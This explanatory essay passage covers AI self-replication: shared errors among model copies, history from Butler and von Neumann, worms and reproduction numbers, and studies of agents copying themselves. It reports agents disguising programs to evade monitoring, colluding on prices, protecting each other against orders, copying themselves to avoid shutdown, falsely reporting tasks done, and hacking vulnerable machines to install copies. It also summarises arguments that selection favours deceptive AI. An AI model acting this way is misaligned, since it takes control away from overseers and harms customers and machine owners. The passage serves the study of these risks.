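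These shared errors affect anyone who uses one model to mark another's work. In the same study, models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they had made the same mistake. They also underestimated stronger models. Many firms now use AI to review code written by AI, and the reviewer can miss a fault because it shares the weakness that caused it.

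The effect can also spread across a whole market. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used the same model with the same job description, 75 per cent would get none. Good judges would also agree to some extent, because they would turn down the same unsuitable people, so the 20 per cent is not all error.

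People's errors overlap too. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write the same program and tested each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Shared errors are a reason to doubt committees too, but a firm can usually reduce them by hiring people with different training. With copies of a single model, the firm can only change the instructions and text that each copy gets. Checks that don't rely on the copies' judgment help more. Carlini's agents could not get a faulty program past GCC by arguing for it, and a test suite gives the same result whoever wrote the code.

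### Whether copies act as one

Bostrom expected a group of copies with a common goal to avoid the quarrels of human organisations. Karnofsky's warning about AI also depends on large numbers of AIs acting together. But a running copy's goal comes partly from its training, which all copies share, and partly from its instructions, which can differ between copies.

To test what happens when instructions conflict, Anthropic's researchers started three copies of a model on separate machines and told each to translate the same program on a fourth machine into a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. They ran this four-hour experiment 120 times per model. In all the models they tested, the copies soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction, and they locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised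 their own programs as somebody else's. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its program identify itself as the rival version so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly fought until one copy locked the others out or time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, often after one copy had used force and then undone it. The copies wrote apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. The experiment shows that copies with the same weights do not necessarily share a purpose. But the researchers gave the copies contradictory orders, so it does not test Bostrom's case, in which all the copies want the same thing.

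Users do not always want copies to make a truce. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers then gave up their assigned tasks. In another experiment, agents colluded at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents that could exchange private messages agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without private messages watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

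Copies can also act alike without cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued that identical reasoners should cooperate, since each can work out that the other will make the same choice. When Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly and could talk to each other, they converged on the same strategy, but they all betrayed each other at the same time and lost most of the rewards.

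Agents have also cooperated without being asked to. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated this way, and Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study of agents that protected each other. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect this from models trained on human writing, since people tend to be protective, so the apparent loyalty may only be imitation. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more robust to say that models do weird things that people should try to understand better. Imitated loyalty causes the same problem as real loyalty for someone who relies on the agents to follow instructions. But the difference matters for predicting what agents will do, because imitation may depend on details of the situation that a fixed goal would override.

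### Looms and server farms

Factories have run many identical machines for two centuries. The Jacquard loom of 1804 wove a pattern from a chain of punched cards, and a mill owner could copy the cards to weave the same silk on fifty looms. Like a model's weights, the cards were useless without a machine to run them. A misplaced hole in a card spoiled the cloth on every loom that used a copy of it.

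Web companies run thousands of identical servers, and a program passes each visitor's request to a server that is free. Because the requests are separate, twice as many servers can handle about twice as many visitors. In the same way, twice as many copies of an AI can translate twice as many letters. Identical machines can also fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

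Engineers have also dealt with identical machines that all do the same thing at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run only 117 of 2.4 million job requests got through. The designers of Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks, faced a similar problem in the 1970s when machines on one cable transmitted at the same moment, so they made each machine wait a random time before trying again. Programs that react to each other can also go wrong even if they don't share a design. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, each of which set its price as a multiple of the other's, pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million.

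A loom, a server and a pricing program each do what a person has set out beforehand, and people decide how to divide the work among them. Today's agents mostly work this way too, as when Carlini's 16 copies picked from a list of failing tests. But Anthropic's 45 agents decided for themselves where to look for security flaws, built tools that nobody had asked for, and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Simple programs could not have made such decisions, but agents that can make them may also decide to lock each other out of a machine.

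## Self-replication before AI, and what follows from it

In the experiments with groups of agents, people decided how many copies to run and started them. A self-replicating system doesn't need anyone to do this, because each copy makes further copies. Writers discussed such machines long before electronic computers existed. Computer worms and engineered organisms have since shown how fast a self-replicating population can grow and what stops the growth.

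### Machines that make machines

In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. He pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines, often of their own kind, but that people still had to build, fuel and repair them. He expected people to keep these tasks and to live under the machines much as horses and dogs live under us, in reasonable comfort. He added that machines might one day develop reproductive organs, because people had every reason to want that. He ended by proposing, perhaps not seriously, that people destroy every machine at once.

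*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of an online history of self-reproducing machines, follows the idea through the next decade. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler dropped the assumption that a machine must make a whole copy of itself. He suggested that machines might reproduce with people's help, just as many flowers need bees to reproduce. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall told a Cambridge discussion club about an imaginary machine that made others like itself, with small accidental differences. The machines best at finding fuel would run longest, so natural selection would apply to them.

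A century after Butler, Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), argued that machines "are very well able to make other machines in their own image". By an image he meant something that does what the original does, even if it looks different. His method copies an electrical device whose insides nobody can see. An engineer feeds random noise into the device and into a set of standard circuits, then multiplies and averages the outputs to find how strongly each circuit should contribute. The results can set the circuits' controls directly, without human intervention. Wiener offered this as proof that machine reproduction is possible. The procedure resembles distillation, because the new machine imitates the old one's outputs, but somebody has to supply the adjustable circuits.

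### Von Neumann's scheme

John von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, described how a machine could build its own successor without a plan that contained a plan of itself, and so on without end. The machine would follow the plan to build the successor, then copy the plan and put the copy in the successor.

His machine sits in a reservoir with many elementary parts of about a dozen kinds floating in it. Component A is a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it. Component B copies any description part by part, without interpreting it. A controller, C, has A build the described machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

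Together, these three components form a machine, D, whose description is called I_D. If somebody inserts I_D into D, the constructor builds a second D, the copier makes a second I_D, and the controller joins them. The result is two identical machines, each with its own description. I_D doesn't need to include a description of itself, because the machine copies it.

Von Neumann also showed how such machines could change. An accidental change to I_D will usually produce a machine that cannot reproduce. But the description can also include an extra device, F, that does some other job. A change to the part about F alters what the machine's descendants do without stopping them from reproducing. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that he knew of simpler ways to make mere copies but wanted to find the requirements for machines that could evolve.

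According to *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the history that covers Butler, von Neumann planned to simulate his machine on a grid of squares. One machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle. The first working version, slightly simplified, appeared in 1995. Its programmer, Pesavento, explains in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that the program uses the description in the same two ways, copying it in one phase and interpreting it in another.

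Living cells fit the scheme closely, although von Neumann proposed it before anyone knew the structure of DNA. DNA is the description. The enzymes that duplicate it are the copier, and they work the same way whatever the genes specify. The constructor consists mainly of ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to transcripts of the genes. Other proteins act as the controller by timing DNA copying and cell division so that each new cell gets a complete copy.

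In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner contrasts von Neumann with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had suggested that chromosomes contain both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out. Chromosomes contain the plan, which includes a description of the means, but DNA does nothing without working ribosomes. A virus has a description but no ribosomes, so it can reproduce only inside a cell. A stored copy of an AI model is in a similar position because its weights cannot build a chip.

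*From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann's scheme leaves out fuel, energy and repair. The scheme also depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that anyone who chose overly large parts would "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". If the parts in the reservoir are finished computers, reproduction means little more than copying a file.

### Copying, starting and building

People use "self-replication" for three achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is copying a file, which any computer can do. It needs only von Neumann's copier, and the result is a stored copy.

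A program self-replicates if it copies itself to another computer and starts the copy there, and the copy can do the same. Computer worms work this way, as viruses do in cells. An AI model would have to get access to suitable chips, transfer its weights and the program that runs them, and start that program. For Mistral Large 4, that means moving about a terabyte of data to a machine with at least 14 H100s. An agent that uses a model over the internet can spread more easily by copying its instructions to another computer and sending requests to the same developer from there. But every copy stops working if the developer cuts off access.

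The hardest step is building the hardware as well. Bacteria do this from sugar and a few salts, but no machine makes its own chips. A modern chip factory costs 20 billion dollars or more, and a silicon wafer takes about three months to go through its thousand or more steps. The most advanced factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A system that reproduced its own chips would have to run the factory, make the lithography machines and the tools that make those, and produce the memory, the pure chemicals and the electricity.

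Engineers have built or designed partly self-replicating machines. The RepRap, a 3D printer first built in the 2000s, prints its own plastic parts, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. A 1980 NASA study included a design for a lunar factory that would grow from about 100 tonnes of equipment and copy itself in roughly a year. It would still have needed some parts from Earth, including microelectronics.

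Industry as a whole already reproduces itself in the broad sense of *Erewhon*, since engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. That process depends on people and is slow compared with seizing machines that already exist. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so a population of AI copies that had filled all available chips could grow no faster than that, however quickly each copy could duplicate itself.

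### The reproduction number

Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day and lasts T days on average before somebody removes it. The reproduction number, the average number of new copies that each one makes, is

R = b × T

If every copy makes two others a day and lasts two days, R is 4. The population grows at a rate of b − 1/T, or 1.5 a day, so it doubles every 11 hours. A single copy would have about a million descendants after nine days. If defenders found and removed each copy within ten hours, R would be about 0.8, and the population would die out even though each copy still reproduced at the same rate.

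Growth also stops when copies run out of places to run. If there are K suitable places and N are already occupied, a copy that tries places at random succeeds less often as N rises. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − N/T

and settles at K × (1 − 1/R). With R at 4, that is three quarters of the available places. The same fraction tells defenders how much protection they need. If they make three quarters of the places unsuitable beforehand, each copy makes only one successor on average, and the population cannot grow. Vaccination programmes use the same calculation.

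R therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the replicator. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, describe a tropical seaweed, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, which escaped from aquarium outlets and spread along the sea floor off France and California, where it had no predators. In California, divers covered the patches and poisoned them with chlorine, and officials declared it gone in 2006. The seaweed remains widespread in the Mediterranean, where it had spread for years before anyone tried to remove it.

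Brown and Duguid's other example is Thomas Malthus, who projected in 1798 that the human population would double every 25 years, growing 256-fold in two centuries, while food production grew only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold. Farmers produced far more food than he expected, and families had fewer children after they moved to cities. Malthus was right that such growth could not continue, but he was wrong about what would end it.

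### Two worms

A computer virus attaches itself to a program or document and usually needs somebody to open it, while a worm spreads by itself. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that got into computers by exploiting faults in their mail and user-lookup programs, guessing passwords, and using links between machines that accepted each other's users without a password. It ran only on certain Sun and VAX computers that used versions of the Berkeley Unix operating system.

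Morris apparently did not mean to do damage. His worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but he feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. The commonly quoted estimate that it reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, was little more than a guess. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and circulated repairs within about a day, but some sites had disconnected from the network and did not receive them.

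The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 spread much faster, and researchers measured it much better. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so a complete copy fitted in one network message. It exploited a fault in Microsoft's database software by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all, within ten minutes.

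A rough calculation explains this speed. Each infected machine sent out about 4,000 copies a second on average. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one attempt in 57,000 succeeded. Each infected machine therefore infected another about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured one. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies had filled the network connections they needed to spread.

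People could not have responded in time. At the measured doubling time, each copy started another about every 12 seconds. If administrators took an hour on average to disconnect an infected machine, R was close to 300 at the start, and they could have prevented the outbreak only by protecting more than 99 per cent of the vulnerable machines beforehand. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it. Network operators eventually blocked the type of message that Slammer used, and restarting a machine removed the worm from its memory. Slammer disrupted cash machines and airline bookings, but its author had not written it to destroy anything.

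A worm that had to carry a large AI model would spread much more slowly than Slammer did. Sending one of Slammer's messages over a 100-megabit connection takes 32 millionths of a second, while sending the weights of Mistral Large 4 takes 23 hours. Far fewer computers can run such a model than were running vulnerable databases in 2003. But slow replicators can still have a high reproduction number (R). If a copy lasts a month before anyone notices it and starts one other copy a week, R is above 4. Defenders would have weeks to find the worm, compared with seconds for Slammer.

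### Engineered organisms

When engineers alter a plant's genes, they change only the description in von Neumann's scheme, and the cell supplies the constructor, the copier and the controller. Engineered organisms are therefore the only technology that already builds its own hardware from raw materials.

Some engineered crops have spread where nobody wanted them. In 2010, researchers surveyed roadsides in North Dakota for canola, which companies had engineered to survive one or the other of two weedkillers. They found large populations growing wild, including plants that resisted both. No company sold that combination, so the plants must have crossed with each other. In 2000, StarLink, an engineered maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in human food. Brown and Duguid report that its developer, Aventis, had earned less than a million dollars from licensing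 it and faced costs of hundreds of millions. People did part of the spreading, though, because much of the mixing happened in grain stores and on trucks.

Engineers can also push the reproduction number below one. The British company Oxitec has released male mosquitoes with a gene that kills most of their offspring before adulthood, so the gene disappears unless the company keeps releasing more. Seed companies planned crops with sterile seeds. These would have limited escapes too, but farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. Monsanto suspended its research on them after protests.

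Escaped crops have so far been expensive and annoying, but not catastrophic. This is weak evidence about other organisms, because breeders had adapted canola and maize to ploughed and fertilised fields. An organism designed to spread would be a harder test.

### Joy and his critics

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that replication separates robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots the size of molecules) from all earlier technologies. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He also argued that a small group or an individual could cause a disaster with these technologies. Nuclear weapons required rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities, but the new technologies might need only knowledge, and replication would do the work that once took a large programme. He thought scientists should give up the most dangerous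 lines of research.

Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could replicate. He considered this a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network, and he expected real danger only when replication reached the physical world. This distinction has weakened since 2000. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, and Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the health service in England had to cancel over 19,000 appointments. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran, by a widely cited estimate. The worms could do this without building anything because hospitals and factories had come to depend on the machines they infected.

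The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but not the remedy. His test case was the computer virus, a self-replicating entity that had not existed a few decades earlier. People first feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers built defences that, he wrote, kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers. He did not show how he got this figure. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that this was why people put only moderate effort into stopping them, and that they would try much harder against a replicator that could kill on a large scale.

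More effort helps only if there is time to use it. Slammer infected most of its targets before anyone could have analysed it, so only earlier precautions could have worked. WannaCry stopped spreading within a day because a researcher registered a web address he found in its code, without knowing that the worm would shut down if the address existed. The record of success that Kurzweil cites is real, but it depended partly on malware authors who made mistakes or did not try to do much harm.

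Kurzweil also objected that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, to less responsible people. He preferred narrow prohibitions, such as a rule against building devices that can replicate in the natural environment. He recommended the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", a design in which a replicating device has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server because it doesn't contain them. In von Neumann's terms, the device has a constructor but no description. Companies that keep a model's weights on their own servers have similar control over agents that use the model, as long as nobody steals the weights.

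John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had looked at technology in isolation. In their view, society and technology shape each other. Physicists in the 1940s had extended a trend to predict nuclear-powered cars and houses, overlooking costs, accidents, protests and regulation. In the late 1990s engineered crops also seemed unstoppable, until European regulators, Indian farmers and American food companies intervened. Institutions and habits, from sewers to the reporting of diseases, have repeatedly hindered things that replicate. Brown and Duguid also observed that a network that spreads a virus can spread the cure, and that users can disconnect their machines.

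They also cited Merkle, who said that artificial replicators are not robust enough to survive outside carefully controlled surroundings. This is a good reply to Joy's argument about robots. Joy called it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but that step would require mines, factories and power stations. The reply works less well for software, because people have already built the surroundings it needs all over the world and want to keep them running. A home computer is easy to disconnect, but disconnecting a hospital or a large data centre can do as much harm as the worm.

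In 2001, Brown and Duguid also relied on the limits of machines, and this part of their argument has aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. They thought artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until machines could enter a debate, reach an agreement or "engineer a cartel". In Anthropic's experiments, agents have since negotiated truces and fixed prices in a simulated market. The argument that society adapts can hold even for capable machines, but only if society adapts faster than the replicators spread or change.

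### Will natural selection apply to AI?

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, none of which requires genes or even living things. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Many developers will produce models with different abilities and habits. New versions will resemble old ones, because developers build on models that worked and imitate those of their rivals. Firms will run more copies of the models that serve them best. The models don't need to replicate themselves for this to happen, because people copy them. Hendrycks expects competition to push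 companies and armies to give AI more autonomy, and he thinks competition will favour systems that deceive people when deception helps them, gain influence and are hard to replace.

A small advantage in copying compounds over many rounds. Suppose a variant starts with 1 per cent of all running copies, and its numbers grow 10 per cent more than its rival's in each round. After 50 rounds it has 54 per cent, and after 97 rounds it has 99 per cent. The same calculation applies to any trait that increases the number of copies, such as accuracy if firms choose models for it.

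Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions only in a minimal sense. They compare it with domestication. Wolves whose breeding people controlled became dogs, which are generally friendlier, because people kept the animals they liked. Developers also choose which models to continue, and they can choose obedient and harmless ones. A competitive market need not produce selfish machines if customers want helpful ones. Butler made a similar observation in 1863, writing that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals.

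Much then depends on who does the selecting and what they can see. Breeders get the traits they select and sometimes others that come with them, such as bulldogs' breathing problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company had not intended this, and later said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training had probably contributed. It withdrew the update within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Developers would find it much harder to remove a tendency that appeared only when nobody was checking.

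Some breeders also want harmful traits. In July 2001, the first version of the Code Red worm spread poorly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses. A few days later, somebody released a version without the mistake, and it infected about 359,000 computers in 14 hours. A person had supplied this variation and selected it for spreading, so the worm was as much a product of human choice as any dog breed.

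Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could produce dangerous traits if very capable AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Copying alone would not be enough for this kind of evolution, which also needs variation. A bacterium makes roughly one uncorrected error in its DNA per thousand divisions, and these errors supply that variation. Copies of a model's weights are exact, so they don't vary. Some copies would still last longer than others, perhaps because they were on a neglected server, but they would have no differences to pass on.

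Variation could come from further training, which takes more computing than running the model, or from the text that running copies pass to each other. In small experiments for *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly fed models their own answers. Two small models soon began repeating passages word for word. A larger one, Mistral 7B, kept repeating the same message with small changes to words such as "essential" and "vital". The researchers did not test whether better versions displaced the others.

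A population of exact copies could still grow, so Joy's problem can arise without Hendrycks's. If such copies spread to other people's computers, a method that stopped one should at least stop the others, until a person or one of the copies changed the weights.

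## Tests of AI systems copying themselves

A population of AI copies can grow without people only if a model can make at least one working copy by itself. Several research groups have tested this and found success rates from 0 to 90 per cent. The rates are hard to compare because the experiments differed. In some, a model copied its own weights, while in others it installed a different company's model. Some researchers gave the model access to the target computer, and others had it break into machines they had deliberately left vulnerable.

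### Copying to a machine the researchers supplied

In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in 90 per cent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay written a few weeks later, points out that each copy ran on a separate file system, a much easier target than a stranger's computer. It also notes that the research had statistical gaps and that both models were weaker than the best available at the time.

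*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test by the same group. It covered 32 AI systems, each consisting of a language model and a program that let it type commands into a computer. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but not how. The system had to log in to a target, transfer the program and its own weights, and start both there. The target was a walled-off section of a single physical server, with basic software already installed. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered requests and could run without the original.

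Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The smallest of the eleven had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded once. One with 123 billion parameters succeeded seven times. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. A system that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been able to copy themselves occasionally.

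Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system copied itself without being told to, after finding signs during an unrelated task that people intended to shut it down. Other systems copied themselves to machines that lacked some software or had too little disk space, or avoided a shutdown when the researchers told them to.

The Fudan group chose mainly open-weight models because a closed model cannot make an independent copy of itself without access to its weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on steps of replication and judged the risk minimal, although those models ranked well above the ones in the Fudan study. Pan and colleagues suspect that the results depend partly on the program around the model, and complain that neither company described its program in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The tasks also differed, as the Fudan systems did not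 have to pay for a computer, break into one or hide from its owner.

### Testing each step separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tests called *RepliBench* in 2025. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computers, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time without people regaining control. It covers these with 20 families of tasks, using simulated payment services and cloud providers. In one family, a model had to install a copy of a given model on another machine, and the test then checked whether the copy could do the same.

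The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would score above 50 per cent, because its chance of failing ten times in a row is slightly under a half. This measure is reasonable if a model can retry without being noticed, but it exaggerates how reliably the model can do the task.

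Models were good at renting computers from cloud providers and handling cryptocurrency. They had more trouble taking weights from behind realistic defences and setting up copies that kept running. All failed the test that imitated a bank's identity check, so a model would probably have needed a human accomplice to open an account. UK AISI expected newer image generators to make this test much easier.

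The scores may also underestimate the models' abilities. Some models did nothing but reported that they had finished the task, and others identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

The institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, but cautioned that models might not do as well under real conditions.

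RepliBench was designed to show that a model cannot replicate. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to do them all in a row. If replication took ten steps and a model got each one right 90 per cent of the time, it would complete all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a test in which an agent found a weakness in about 80 per cent of cases and got in through it in 53 per cent of those. Once in, it copied itself 88 per cent of the time, using some ready-made tools that the researchers had supplied, so its overall success rate was about 37 per cent. In this test, breaking in was much harder than copying.

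### Copying to deliberately vulnerable machines

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, reports an experiment that tested the steps together. Palisade, an AI safety group in Berkeley, set up computers that each had one of four kinds of deliberate weakness. An agent had to break into one without help and start a model there, along with a copy of the agent's program and instructions.

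Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Both installed copies of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, as some press reports wrongly claimed. Claude's weights remained on the servers that Anthropic uses, and an agent would have had to steal them first to copy them.

When Claude installs Qwen, any further copying depends on Qwen's ability, so the best evidence of self-replication in this experiment comes from the Qwen models' attempts to copy their own weights. Qwen3.5, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6, with only 27 billion, succeeded in 33 per cent and ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. If Claude installs a Qwen model that succeeds a third of the time, the chance that Claude's first attempt and the new copy's first attempt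 both succeed is 27 per cent.

With a success rate of one in three, a copy that can make more than three attempts before somebody removes it leaves more than one successor on average, so the number of copies can grow. Palisade Research also showed that copies could infect further machines. Outside the laboratory, the number of attempts a copy gets would depend on how soon defenders notice the failed ones, which the experiment did not measure.

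Models improved quickly at this test. Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026), who ran it, found that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 6 per cent and GPT-5 scored zero. Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Opus 4.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared the test machines to "soft jelly". According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he thought the research was valuable but expected less frightening results in a company with even medium monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiment supports that warning for models whose weights anyone can download, but much less for Claude or GPT.

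Another objection, from experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good argument about the largest models, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen takes up only 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry that in 36 minutes, and people send files of that size for ordinary reasons, such as backups.

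### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published research on whether small models could spread across household electronics, which are often poorly secured. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concludes from several experiments that small models may be months away from being able to do this, though none of the experiments shows a small model doing it.

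In one experiment, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of the nine types tested, from small hobbyist boards to a Google data-centre chip. A conventional worm, such as the Morris worm of 1988, can spread only to the kinds of machine its author prepared it for, but an AI worm might work out the details of a new machine itself.

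Zhou and Freeman also tested whether cheap devices can run a useful model. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* reports that each box cost about 55 dollars and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for one box to hold the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. That is about a twentieth of the speed of human thought. If making a copy takes as many tokens as GPT-5 needs for an hour-long programming task, these boxes would need between three days and a month.

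The researchers placed an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices in the cloud and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the task without GLM-5.2 directing it, although smaller ones could do individual steps.

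Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters, and its weights take up more than a terabyte, enough to fill the memory of over 250 of the TV boxes. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1, which has only 8 billion parameters, on each device. No model small enough to fit on the devices was good enough to spread. Zhou and Freeman had also removed some of the security that an attacker would normally face. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, noted that the target machines needed no password, that the researchers' own software started the agents, and that the researchers had told them to spread. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what the headline claimed.

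Nolan reports that small models improved when each copy left notes for its successors. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent later. The weights stayed the same, so the notes must account for the improvement. Exact copies could therefore adapt by passing on text, without further training.

Anthropic's forecast is narrower than many reports of it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) says that small models could be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman predict that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by then, and that real replicators "may be possible soon after". A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to find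 its own way into devices with some protection and work at the speed those devices allow. It is too early to judge the forecast. It may fail if there is a limit to how much skill fits into a small model, though small models have repeatedly caught up with much larger ones from a year or so earlier.

Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* quotes two security experts who disagreed about how much the experiments mean. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, said there might be no single place to shut down an AI that ran across many devices. The experiment did have a single place to shut down, the server that ran GLM-5.2, but Li's point would apply to a model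 small enough to run on the devices.

According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after recent incidents with rogue AI, but said nobody knew how likely it was. Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

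### What a copy needs to keep running

Even if a model can copy itself reliably, each copy needs a computer for as long as it runs. It can rent one with money it has earned, or use somebody else's without permission.

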